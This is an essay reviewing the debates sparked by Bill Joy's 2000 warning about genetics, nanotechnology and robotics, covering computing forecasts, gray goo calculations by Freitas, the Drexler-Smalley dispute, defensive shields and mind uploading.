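| | Doubling time | Doublings in 30 years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
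| Joy | 18 months | 20 | about a million |
| Kurzweil | 12 months | 30 | about a billion |

The two forecasts for 2030 therefore differ by a factor of a thousand, but the dates they imply for computers as complex as the brain are about ten years apart. Kurzweil had written that the most advanced computers were about a million times simpler than the brain, give or take a factor of ten or a hundred. Joy's million-fold gain would close a gap of that size by 2030, while Kurzweil's yearly doubling would close it in twenty years, by 2020. Joy wrote that his figure would be "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec".

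### Why molecular electronics changed Joy's mind

Until 1999 Joy thought that Moore's Law might hold only until about 2010, when chipmakers would begin to reach physical limits. He saw no obvious replacement that would arrive in time. At one doubling every 18 months, ten more years would have made computers about a hundred times as powerful, which was still only one ten-thousandth of the power he thought intelligent machines required.

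Molecular electronics offered a way past this limit. Chipmakers make transistors by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, and they can shrink the patterns only so far. Molecular circuits would not need these patterns. Brosl Hasslacher and Mark Reed, an electrical engineer and device physicist, persuaded Joy that progress had been "rapid and radical", and he concluded that computing could keep up with Moore's Law for another thirty years.

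The same news made Joy take nanotechnology seriously again. He expected molecular electronics, a branch of nanotechnology, to become "enormously lucrative within this decade" and its profits to attract investment to the rest of the field, including work on assemblers.

Joy had better grounds for his conclusion about computing than for the one about assemblers. A working molecular circuit would be direct evidence that computers could keep improving, but it would not show that molecules could build things, and investors might fund better chips without funding assemblers. Joy's forecast also depended on molecular circuits much more than Kurzweil's did, since Kurzweil had a list of possible successors to the flat silicon chip and needed only one to work.

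Joy disagreed with Kurzweil about what engineers would manage to do with this computing power. When he designed software and chips, he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, because the systems were so fragile and clearly could not think. The prospect of human-level computing power made him wonder whether his tools might help someone else build such a machine. His experience with unreliable software made him doubt that the project would go well.

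That experience could equally support Vinge's point that unmanageable software might prevent such machines from ever being built, in which case nobody would need to fear them. Joy did not address this objection. His position is consistent if a machine can be capable without being reliable, and his fears about engineered diseases and self-copying devices don't depend on thinking machines.

Kurzweil thought the software problem was exaggerated. He pointed out that the programs that landed airplanes and monitored patients in intensive care rarely broke down, and said he knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software.

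### Would faster machines be smarter?

In 2002, Kurzweil said in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* that far fewer people than three years earlier doubted that computer hardware would match the brain's capacity, but that some still doubted whether anyone would write the software.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, was one of those who doubted the forecasts. In a *Technology Review* column replying to Joy, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he argued that faster chips and machines would not necessarily get smarter, "let alone lead to self-replication". He also thought people were too bad at judging technology to decide in advance what to give up, since they could not even agree whether cars had been good for society.

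Kurzweil and Dertouzos then debated the point in the same magazine, in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Kurzweil replied that machines were already getting smarter. He had recently used speech-translation software to talk with a person who spoke only German, which had not been feasible a few years earlier. He added that a technology can be dangerous without human-level intelligence, and that self-replication does not need much intelligence, as computer viruses show. This last point is his best because it covers the engineered diseases and nanomachines that worried Joy, while Dertouzos's objection about machine intelligence applies mainly to robots.

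Speech software did not impress Dertouzos. Systems at his own laboratory understood English, Spanish and Mandarin, but only on narrow subjects such as the weather or airline bookings. He reserved the word "intelligence" for the ability to reason with common sense, and thought nobody yet had grounds to say whether machines would achieve it. Kurzweil, by contrast, complained that people stop calling something artificial intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Dertouzos's uncertainty was reasonable in 2000, but it gave him little basis for reassuring Joy, because it left open the possibility of dangerous machines.

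Dertouzos also argued that exponential change stops when technology reaches its users. Word processors run on millions of transistors, he said, but have not helped anyone write better than Socrates or Descartes. He thought that human needs and the ratio of good people to evil ones stay the same, so technology would not "automatically cause us to be engulfed by evil". This does not answer Joy's fear of knowledge-enabled mass destruction, because even if the share of murderous people stays constant, the danger grows when each of them can kill many more people.

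Lanier made the more detailed case about software in his essay *One Half a Manifesto*. He accepted that memory, processor speed and communications might grow exponentially, but saw no such growth in the quality of what people did with them. He considered software brittle and thought it "essentially impossible" to get a computer to do complicated work reliably in a form that people could later modify. He also thought computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier.

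Kurzweil called this "engineer's pessimism", meaning that people absorbed in today's difficulties fail to see where their field is heading. He invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He also compared a 1985 speech recognition package, which cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of a thousand words and required three hours of training, with a 2001 package that cost $50, had a vocabulary of a hundred thousand words and required five minutes. But part of that gain came from faster hardware, so the comparison does not measure progress in software alone.

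Kurzweil's estimate for software development comes closer to supporting Lanier. He thought that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, and that three or four people could now do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. Over thirty years, doubling every six years multiplies productivity by 32, while doubling every year multiplies hardware performance by about a billion. If programmers had to write a mind line by line, its arrival date would depend on progress in software, and Kurzweil's hardware curves would be of little use in predicting it.

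Kurzweil proposed to copy the brain's methods by *reverse engineering*, which means working out from a finished product how it operates, rather than have programmers write the software line by line. He complained that Lanier had ignored this part of his argument. The researcher Lloyd Watts had modeled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, and his software could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years and considered this estimate conservative. He expected the necessary hardware in 2020 and the software in about 2030.

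Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design could not be impossibly complicated. He estimated that the genome, with repetition removed, holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. The brain's 100 trillion connections hold far more, so he concluded that most of that detail must come from growth and experience. Neural networks and similar methods already organized themselves in this way, and their designers could not predict everything they would do.

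The genome also illustrates the weak point of this plan. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2002 that researchers had most of its raw data but did not yet fully understand it. A complete brain scan could leave them in the same position. His second route, through systems that learn, has fared better. Today's language models are neural networks that improve with more data and computing power, though their builders did not copy the brain region by region. Lanier's complaint about handwritten programs was sound, but it did not rule out producing software this way.

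### The people missing from the forecasts

Some critics thought society would keep the forecasts from coming true. In October 2000 Carnegie Mellon University held a conference on whether computers would help or hinder building a good world by 2050. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), most of the speakers believed that machines would equal or surpass human reasoning by then, and mainly argued about whether the machines would obey. But Raj Reddy, who founded the university's Robotics Institute, said that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceeded human abilities.

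Reddy accepted the hardware trend and expected storage to become so cheap that recording everything a person said and did from birth to death would cost less than a pizza. He objected on the basis of a forecast about money, but companies have since spent many billions on AI, much of it in the hope of exceeding human abilities. Joy's friend David Gelernter objected at the same conference that a machine would not think until it could reproduce the whole range of the mind, including emotion and dreams. In an article with Richard Vigilante, George Gilder, the host at Lake Tahoe, also rejected the premise that Kurzweil and Joy shared.

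John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, made the fullest argument about society. Their *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) accused both optimists and pessimists of "technological tunnel vision". In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither group allowed for the protesters, regulators, worried neighbors and treaties that together greatly slowed nuclear development. Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable until 1999. Within a year, Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds and consumers were boycotting modified foods.

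Brown and Duguid also thought that Joy treated huge steps as small ones. They joked that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", and cited Joy's leap from computer simulations to nanotechnology out of control as one example. Drexler and his fellow nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had simulated molecular devices at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where they worked with Brown and Duguid. Brown and Duguid accepted that the simulations showed such devices were possible in theory, but pointed out that nobody had described in any detail how to get from a simulation to a practical system. This criticism applies directly to Joy's step from molecular circuits to assemblers.

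Brown and Duguid were less accurate about intelligent machines. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with a five-year-old's ability to learn, use language or apply common sense. Language models have since made the part about language outdated. They also described robots as unable to learn in any significant way, though neural networks that learned from examples already existed.

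Kurzweil's general answer to such arguments was that every point on his curves represented "an intense human drama of innovation and competition". He found it remarkable that such chaos produced smooth trends. On this view, the curves already include the effects of society. That is plausible for computer chips, which customers kept buying and few people opposed, but it would have been a poor guide to nuclear power, where public opposition and regulation changed the trend.

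Brown and Duguid's examples are limited because a nuclear plant or a seed company is large and easy to find. Joy was worried about individuals with dangerous knowledge, and protests and boycotts have little effect on them. Brown and Duguid also valued warnings like Joy's. They thought Thomas Malthus, who predicted famine, and H. G. Wells, who feared that technology would crush society, had helped to prevent these outcomes by alerting people to them. They were grateful to Joy for the same reason, although they thought he had paid too little attention to how society would respond.

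Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. This separates two claims that Brown and Duguid made together in 2000, that intelligent machines were remote and that society would shape their use. Progress in AI has badly weakened the first claim, but the second remains plausible for technologies that spread through companies, schools and governments. The second claim is less reassuring about a designed disease, which can spread without any institution choosing to adopt it.

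## Could anyone defend against self-replicating technology?

Joy thought that nobody could build defenses against self-replicating technology in time, and that defenses strong enough to work would be at least as dangerous as the threat. Kurzweil expected defenses to develop alongside the threats, as antivirus software had. Researchers can settle part of this dispute with arithmetic, because a machine that copies itself needs material and energy and gives off heat.

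### Why Joy feared small groups

Joy's argument about knowledge-enabled mass destruction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a large one.
2. Making them takes knowledge, but no rare materials or large facilities.
3. Companies develop them for profit, so the knowledge spreads widely.
4. Individuals and small groups will therefore gain the power of mass destruction.

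Governments had developed the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, mostly in military laboratories. Joy contrasted these with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), where companies were doing almost all the work. He thought there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers" for those companies. He expected the result to be a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

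Biology appears on both sides of this contrast. Diseases copied themselves long before anyone could engineer them, so the new danger in biology is that a small laboratory might be able to do work that once took a state program. Kurzweil agreed, writing that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. Joy had other worries about genetic engineering, including modified crops and people dividing themselves into unequal species, but he said his main concern was narrower. He feared that an army, an accident or a terrorist could start a plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel.

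Robots fit the argument least well. Joy thought it was only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species, but robots would need metals, chips and power to build more robots, and a small group with only knowledge would not have them.

Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough to cause mass destruction was open to doubt even in 2000. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, laboratories and trained scientists, repeatedly tried to use biological weapons but caused no known deaths with them. Its members lacked practical skills that they could not learn from reading. Joy was writing about later technology that might make such skills less necessary, so the cult's failure suggests that the danger was further off than he thought, but does not refute him.

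### Ten hours in a bottle

The best-known calculation about self-replication comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint the passage. Drexler imagined a replicator of a billion atoms, with mechanical arms that follow instructions on a molecular tape. Working at a million atoms per second, it would finish a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, or about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions. On its own it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also starts copying, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds:

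10 hours = 36,000 seconds = 36 doublings

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736, or about 69 billion replicators

At that point they would be hard to see. A replicator made of a billion atoms of a material like carbon would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so all 69 billion together would weigh between one and two milligrams. But they would weigh a ton after about 18 hours, and Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

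Drexler's replicators float in a bottle of prepared chemicals. To keep doubling, the machines all need the right material within reach, in a form they can use, and enough energy to assemble it. They must also get rid of their waste heat, which becomes harder as the population grows because heat from the machines in the middle has to pass through those around them. Bacteria can double about as fast, but they have always run out of food before they could outweigh the Earth.

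Joy suspected that self-replication might be easier to start, and so harder to control, than scientists had assumed. He cited an article by the biologist Stuart Kauffman about a peptide, a short chain of 32 amino acids, that speeds up its own production. But the peptide did this by joining ready-made fragments that chemists had supplied, so, like Drexler's replicators, it depended on the chemicals in its bottle.

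*Gray goo* is the hypothetical case in which nanomachines that can copy themselves outside a container consume the living world. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The machines need not be gray or gooey. Nanotechnologists used the name to emphasize that a replicator could outcompete other life for resources and still be less interesting than crabgrass. Joy quoted the passage and added that such an end "could stem from a simple laboratory accident".

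### How fast could gray goo spread?

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first detailed estimate in the spring of 2000, partly in response to Joy's essay. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calls the consumption of the world's living environment *global ecophagy*.

His model begins with the food supply. Ordinary rock holds too little energy to run such machines, but living things offer both carbon to build with and energy to build it. Freitas put the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23 percent is carbon. He estimated that the simplest machine able to digest living matter would have about 70 million atoms and would take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If such machines always had food within reach, their total mass would grow as

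M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the copying time. On this formula, the descendants of one machine would use up the carbon in all living things in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. The formula assumes that each part of a new machine goes to work as soon as it is ready. If only finished machines can work, the mass doubles every 100 seconds and the process takes about three hours.

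Freitas then dropped the assumption of ideal conditions. Machines drifting on the wind from a single site would need about a month to cover the globe, although a release from a million evenly spaced sites would cut this to 40 minutes. The one-month figure applies to the laboratory accident Joy feared, because an accident would start in one place. A shortage of sulfur might also slow the machines. The designs of the time used far more sulfur than living things contain, and the delay in collecting it could make copying take up to 41 times as long, though engineers might find a design that needed less.

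Heat imposes the most important limit. Freitas expected the machines to release about 100 million joules for every kilogram they built. The Earth can lose extra heat only by growing warmer and radiating more of it into space. His figures imply that the last doubling, when the machines consume the second half of the biosphere, would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. A planet 4°C warmer would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun:

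5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months

Machines that worked faster would heat the planet more and be easier to notice. At extreme speeds, they would boil the water in the living things they were digesting. The table shows Freitas's shortest times for the last doubling at different levels of efficiency, converted from seconds.

| Heat released per kilogram | Planet about 4°C warmer | Planet at the boiling point of water |
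|---|---|---|
| 100 million joules | 19 months | 12 days |
| 10 million joules | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 million joules | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 million joules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

The estimate of 20 months is probably too long. Freitas took the figure of 100 million joules per kilogram from Drexler's estimate for finished products, but he applied it to the whole biomass, and by his own account only 23 percent of that could become machines. Counting just the machines gives about 1.2 × 10²³ joules for the conversion, which the warmer planet could shed in a little under five months, still long enough for people to notice.

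Efficiency makes a much larger difference. Drexler thought that 0.1 million joules per kilogram might be possible in theory, which would eliminate most of the warning time. Freitas knew of no design that came close and doubted that early machines would be much more efficient than the enzymes in living cells, which have had eons to improve. His reassurance therefore depends on a prediction about engineering as well as on physics.

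A designer could hide the machines' heat by making them work slowly. Freitas calculated that they would then need many years and would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth. He recommended using satellites to look for unexplained hot spots on the Earth's surface, and sampling soil, sea and air for machines that gave off too little heat to detect that way.

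Freitas concluded that every case he examined allowed early detection, but in one of them the warning was very short. He imagined tiny solar-powered machines that build copies of themselves from the gases in the air until they block out the sun. Starting from a single machine, they could darken the whole sky in two days. Existing instruments could detect the dimming when it reached 1 percent, about three and a half hours before complete darkness. Better dust monitors might detect the machines sooner. Freitas proposed launching 88 kilograms of defensive robots from each of a million sites to sweep the atmosphere with extremely fine nets in about 24 hours. Someone would have to invent, build and station the robots beforehand.

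An attacker might also let machines multiply quietly before they did any damage. Freitas thought that defenders would have the advantage during this period. They could build up their forces in advance, they would not need to spend effort on copying, and it takes less work to disable a complicated machine than to build one. Once the damage started, preparation would be the only one of these advantages to remain in full. To catch an infestation early, he suggested monitoring robots that would visit every cell of every plant, animal and fungus about once a year. He estimated that this would take 10²¹ robots, which would together fill only about 1,000 cubic meters and use about 0.1 percent as much power as humanity did. Few people, however, would welcome robots entering every living cell.

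One reader objected in the mailing-list post *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* that nanotechnology's first military products would be new aircraft and mass-produced nuclear weapons, which people would have to survive before anyone could attack the biosphere. So even if Freitas was right in every detail, he had not found a safe path to nanotechnology.

### Could anyone build an assembler?

Freitas assumed that assemblers would work. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, thought they were impossible. His opponents at the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, call him the leading scientific spokesman for the US government's nanotechnology program and say he wanted to dismiss Joy's concerns because he feared for the program's funding.

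Smalley wrote in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a very small space. To control every atom, an assembler would need many fingers, which would not all fit because they would also be made of atoms. Smalley called this the problem of fat fingers. He also described a problem of sticky fingers, in which an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

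Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let them bond. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar, building proteins by joining amino acids in the order their instructions specify.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, contains the letters in which the two men argued the point at length. Taking up the comparison with cells, Smalley wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so machines like them could never make steel or silicon chips. Drexler replied that his machines would work without water and, much like a factory, would use conveyors and positioning devices instead of drifting molecules. Smalley did not think pushing two molecules together would usually produce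 the reaction an engineer wanted.

Smalley was right that cells do not prove Drexler's case. They show that molecular machinery can copy itself, but not that anyone can build a dry, diamond-like version that eats whatever it touches. However, Smalley's objection to using fingers to position molecules does not rule out every other way of doing it. Neither man had an experiment that could settle the question.

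Joy and Kurzweil were on the same side of the debate over molecular assembly. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) complained that Smalley's position denied both the promise and the peril of the technology, and he predicted that this denial would backfire. If Smalley was right, the gray goo threat in Joy's essay would no longer apply, but engineered disease would remain a threat because the machinery it relies on already exists in every cell.

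### Factories instead of replicators

By 2004 Drexler himself was trying to calm the fear of gray goo. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that manufacturers would not need free-living replicators. They could use *nanofactories*, in which specialized molecular machines stay in fixed places and pass parts along. Such machines could not move around, feed on natural materials or gradually mutate. Drexler (2004) wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that making things with systems that do not copy themselves is also simpler and more efficient.

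A factory could make trillions of robots that were unable to reproduce, which weakens Kurzweil's claim that nanobots must copy themselves because any useful job would take trillions of them. Nanofactories could still build more nanofactories, so production might grow exponentially, but people would control the supply of materials and could shut it off.

Phoenix's center listed five abilities that gray goo would have to combine in one tiny device. It would need to travel, protect itself with a shell, carry and read its own blueprints, turn random chemicals into usable material, and build copies of itself from that material. A part taken out of a nanofactory would have only the last ability. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, the center concluded that molecular manufacturing carried no risk of creating gray goo by accident.

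That is a very confident statement about a technology that did not exist, but people who had tried to design such machines also found the task hard. Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had written his master's thesis on self-replicating automata, was depressed for months after reading *Engines of Creation*. Toth-Fejel (2000) recalled in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* that he and others then discovered how difficult gray goo would be to design. The mathematician John von Neumann had described a self-replicating machine half a century earlier, and nobody had built one yet. Toth-Fejel also thought that an engineer capable of building a free-living replicator could fairly easily make it unable to mutate.

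Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, "with great difficulty and little incentive", but they worried more about other nanotechnological weapons, which would be easier to make and more attractive to governments. The center thought that gray goo would have almost no military or commercial use, but might appeal to blackmailers and irresponsible hobbyists. The laboratory accident Joy feared looks much less likely than he supposed. The extreme individuals he warned about are still a threat, but any who wanted to use gray goo would face a harder engineering problem than the manufacturers did.

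### Joy's objections to a shield

Joy considered two ways to survive without giving up any research. One was to leave the Earth, perhaps using probes that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, and expected the same dangers to follow those who left.

The other idea was to build shields. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had proposed an active shield of nanomachines that would protect the biosphere from dangerous replicators as an immune system protects a body. Joy objected that nothing could stop this shield from attacking the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also thought genetics and robotics were too powerful for anyone to build shields against in the time available. Even if someone could, he expected the side effects of developing the shields to be at least as dangerous as the technologies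 themselves.

Joy compared these shields with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions of the plan, thought that local defenses that let a few percent of the missiles through might be possible, but that a national shield was nonsense. He also suspected that a total defense might be possible in a century or so, but that the technology behind it would yield weapons far worse than missiles.

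The comparison understates the difficulty with replicators, because the ones that get through can multiply. If a defense destroys 97 percent of them and then stops, the remaining 3 percent need only about five doublings to recover. At Drexler's rate, that takes less than an hour and a half. A shield against replicators has to keep working and has to destroy them faster than they appear. Freitas expressed this as a condition on the total mass of the two populations:

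M(defenders) ≥ (time to destroy one replicator ÷ time to copy one) × M(replicators)

If a defender can destroy a replicator in a tenth of the time the replicator takes to copy itself, one defender can hold ten replicators of the same size in check. Freitas expected destruction to be much faster than copying, so defenders could contain the replicators even when outnumbered, as long as they arrived early.

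Joy's fear that a shield would attack the biosphere has a real basis, since immune systems do misfire. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who later worked together at Oxford on threats to human survival, discussed active shields on a mailing list in 1997. In a message quoted in Bostrom's reply, *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (Bostrom, 1997), Sandberg pointed out that immune systems do fairly well against natural "goo", though they use a lot of energy. He thought shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect.

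A species can survive with imperfect immune systems because each animal has its own, and a fault usually kills only that animal. A fault in a single shield for the whole planet could endanger everyone. Freitas partly answered this problem by preferring defensive robots that cannot copy themselves. If they malfunctioned, the damage would depend on how many people had released. Joy was not persuaded. Freitas and Merkle report that later in 2000 he called a nanotechnological shield "outlandishly dangerous".

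The shortage of time is harder to answer. An attacker needs one working design, while the defenders need equipment in place around the world before the attack begins. Freitas and Merkle thought this was a reason to hurry, since blocking research would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might build defenses. They quote Joy as saying in late 2003 that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start", which is much closer to Kurzweil's position than anything in Joy's essay.

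### What computer viruses can show

Kurzweil's main evidence that defenses could keep up was the response to computer viruses, which he described as self-replicating entities that had not existed a few decades earlier. When they first appeared, people worried that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers responded with an "immune system" of protective software, which he judged largely effective. He put the damage from viruses at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people get from computers and networks.

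Kurzweil did not explain how he reached this figure. If computers and networks were worth $5 trillion a year to their users, it would allow for up to $5 billion of damage a year. The figure may well have been right in 2000, but it has little bearing on Joy's fear, because it averages many small losses from which people recovered. If a technology had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying civilization, civilization would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through a century unharmed. If it did, anyone who measured the damage over that time would conclude that the technology was safe.

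Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, and argued that this strengthened his case. Because viruses are rarely deadly, he reasoned, more people are willing to write and release them, and everyone else is relatively relaxed about stopping them. He expected a "vastly more intense" response to a self-replicating threat that could kill on a large scale.

He was probably right that fewer people would release something deadly, but Joy's argument requires only a few. The history of computer viruses also supports Joy's view that dangerous abilities spread to people with little skill. Freitas and Merkle retell a report by the journalist Clive Thompson, who in 2004 visited an Austrian programmer whose online tool produced malicious software to order. Thompson could use it by answering a few simple questions. He described how skilled writers published viruses without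 releasing them, and young imitators who barely understood the code then released them. But he also found that some of the skilled writers sent each new virus to antivirus companies first, which gave the defenders a head start.

The coronavirus pandemic tested Kurzweil's prediction that deadlier threats would draw stronger responses. Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and health workers began giving people a fully tested vaccine that December. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, so the response was far stronger than the response to any computer virus. But governments had reported about 1.5 million deaths before vaccinations began.

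A strong response to a self-replicating technology can still come too late because the threat grows exponentially. If an outbreak doubles every week, it grows tenfold in a little over three weeks, so a defense ten times as powerful makes up for only that much delay. Kurzweil showed why people would try harder against a deadly replicator, but he also needed to show that they would start sooner.

### Attack and defense in software and in living things

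Defenders of software have advantages that doctors lack. They can copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost, switch off an infected computer and restore its contents from a backup. They can also redesign the system that the attacker exploits. But people are often slow to install repairs. In May 2017 the WannaCry program spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals, two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. AI tools that find flaws can help both attackers and defenders, but they make this delay more dangerous, because an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw much faster than an organization can repair all its machines.

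Defenses against disease take longer to deploy than defenses against computer viruses, and the losses are permanent. A vaccine has to pass tests, factories have to make it, and people have to agree to take it. Doctors cannot restore a patient from a backup or redesign the human body between outbreaks. Diseases and the insects that carry them also evolve on their own, while a computer virus usually stays the same until someone rewrites it. Joy gave the examples of bacteria that became resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes that became resistant to DDT.

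People who use biological weapons also face difficulties, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures show. They cannot test how a disease will spread through the world before they release it, and they cannot stop it from infecting their own side afterward. These problems would deter a government more than the kind of person Joy had in mind, who might not care about them.

The best defenses work before anyone has identified the threat. Kurzweil credited improved sanitation and antibiotics with freeing people from the plagues of earlier centuries. Clean water protects against new waterborne diseases as well as old ones, and ventilation and masks do the same for airborne diseases. These defenses do not depend on laboratories outpacing attackers, and they have none of the side effects that Joy feared from a shield of nanomachines.

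Freitas's satellites would work on the same principle, since they could detect gray goo by its heat, whatever its design. An engineered disease would give no such signal. Its first victims might appear to have an ordinary illness, and cases could double several times before doctors realized anything was wrong. Joy's argument is therefore stronger for genetics than for nanotechnology, although gray goo became the most famous danger in his essay.

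## Would people merge with intelligent machines or be replaced by them?

Joy worried that people might come to depend on intelligent robots, lose out to them in the market or choose to become them. None of this would require anyone to release the robots as a weapon, so the worry differed from his fears about gray goo or an engineered disease. Kurzweil welcomed the idea of people becoming machines and thought they would still be people afterwards, but Joy feared that "our humanity may well be lost".

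### The merger Kurzweil expected

Kurzweil thought that doctors had already begun the merger. In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think* (Kurzweil, 2000), he pointed to implants that suppressed the tremors of Parkinson's disease, and to a deaf friend who could hear him through a cochlear implant. Scientists at Emory University had put a chip in the brain of a paralyzed stroke patient, who could begin to communicate through it. Surgeons can place such devices at only a few points, but Kurzweil expected that by 2029 people would swallow or inject billions of nanobots, which would settle beside neurons throughout the brain. The nanobots could replace signals from the senses, so that a person would feel as if they were somewhere else. They could also extend the brain's abilities.

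Nanobots would make uploading possible too. A condemned murderer had already let scientists scan his body and brain, and the 10 billion bytes of data were available on the Internet. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the scan contained less than one byte for every ten thousand of them. Scanners could capture finer detail only from very close, so Kurzweil proposed sending them through the brain's capillaries. He estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a device one millimeter across in 2000 would be about 6 micrometers across in 2030, slightly smaller than a red blood cell. It would still need power, a way to steer and a way to transmit its findings, and making devices smaller does not guarantee that they will have these.

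Kurzweil opened the article with a scene from this future. A woman named Nellie calls her friend Winston through her brain implant and meets him in a virtual Paris café, while another part of him attends a business meeting in Chicago. When she asks for the real Winston, he tells her that an accident destroyed his body a few weeks ago and that only the upload is left. Winston can now live as long as someone maintains his file. Kurzweil compared such files to old reels of computer tape, which become unreadable unless people keep copying them into new formats.

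According to the forecasts in Computer Graphics World (2000), there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers by 2099. Most conscious beings would have no permanent body, and humans who existed as software would vastly outnumber those who still thought with neurons. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* adds that life expectancy would no longer be a meaningful term for intelligent beings. It also predicts that people without neural implants would be unable to converse meaningfully with people who had them. Kurzweil presented the merger as something people would choose, but on this forecast anyone who refused would be at a serious disadvantage.

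### Would the upload still be the person?

Kurzweil's case for survival starts from the idea that the particles in a brain change constantly, while their arrangement changes only gradually. He compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes around a rock in a stream, which can last for years although the water passes through it in milliseconds. If a person is such a pattern, a computer that continues it could arguably be the same person. The comparison exaggerates how much of the brain's material is replaced, since most neurons last a lifetime and keep much of their DNA, but enough does change to support his point.

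Kurzweil also saw that a copy of a person might not be the same person. In his example, technicians scan him in his sleep and start up a New Ray, who remembers growing up in Queens and reports that the process worked. They then wake the old Ray and tell him that they no longer need his body. Kurzweil wrote that he would conclude that New Ray "is not me, because I'm still here".

Kurzweil took the problem further in his contribution to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002). The dilemma runs as follows:

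1. A copy of Kurzweil is not Kurzweil, who might not even know that the copy existed.
2. If someone makes the copy and then destroys the original, Kurzweil has died, even if nobody notices.
3. Replacing his brain a little at a time has the same result, a new Ray and no old one, so it should also kill him.
4. But his body already replaces much of its material a little at a time, and he survives that.

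In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil held that a copy of a person's brain probably would not be the original person, but that gradually replacing the brain would preserve identity. Mind Matters (2025) objects that both procedures preserve the pattern perfectly, so if only one preserves the person, a person must be more than a pattern.

The objection is sound, but Kurzweil could answer it by adding a requirement of continuity. His own comparison supports this, because a second stream dug to the same shape would not be the first stream. But he would then have to say how slow the replacement must be, and it is hard to see why a thousand small steps should preserve a person over ten years but not over ten seconds. He would also have to accept that a person uploaded from a scan would be dead, so Nellie would be having coffee with a close copy of Winston.

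Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher in the movement to enhance humans through technology, argued that uploading could not preserve identity. As The New Atlantis reports, he thought its supporters claimed to believe that only matter exists, yet treated the mind as separate from the body. Moravec had come close to admitting this in the title of an early essay on mind transfer, *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986).

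Searle doubted that the computer would contain a conscious being. Reviewing Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books in April 1999, he accepted every forecast about computing power but called that power irrelevant to consciousness. He argued that a computer manipulates symbols that mean nothing to it, so it can simulate what a brain does without producing what a brain produces, just as a perfect simulation of the stomach would not digest a pizza. Kurzweil predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would come to believe them. Searle replied that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious".

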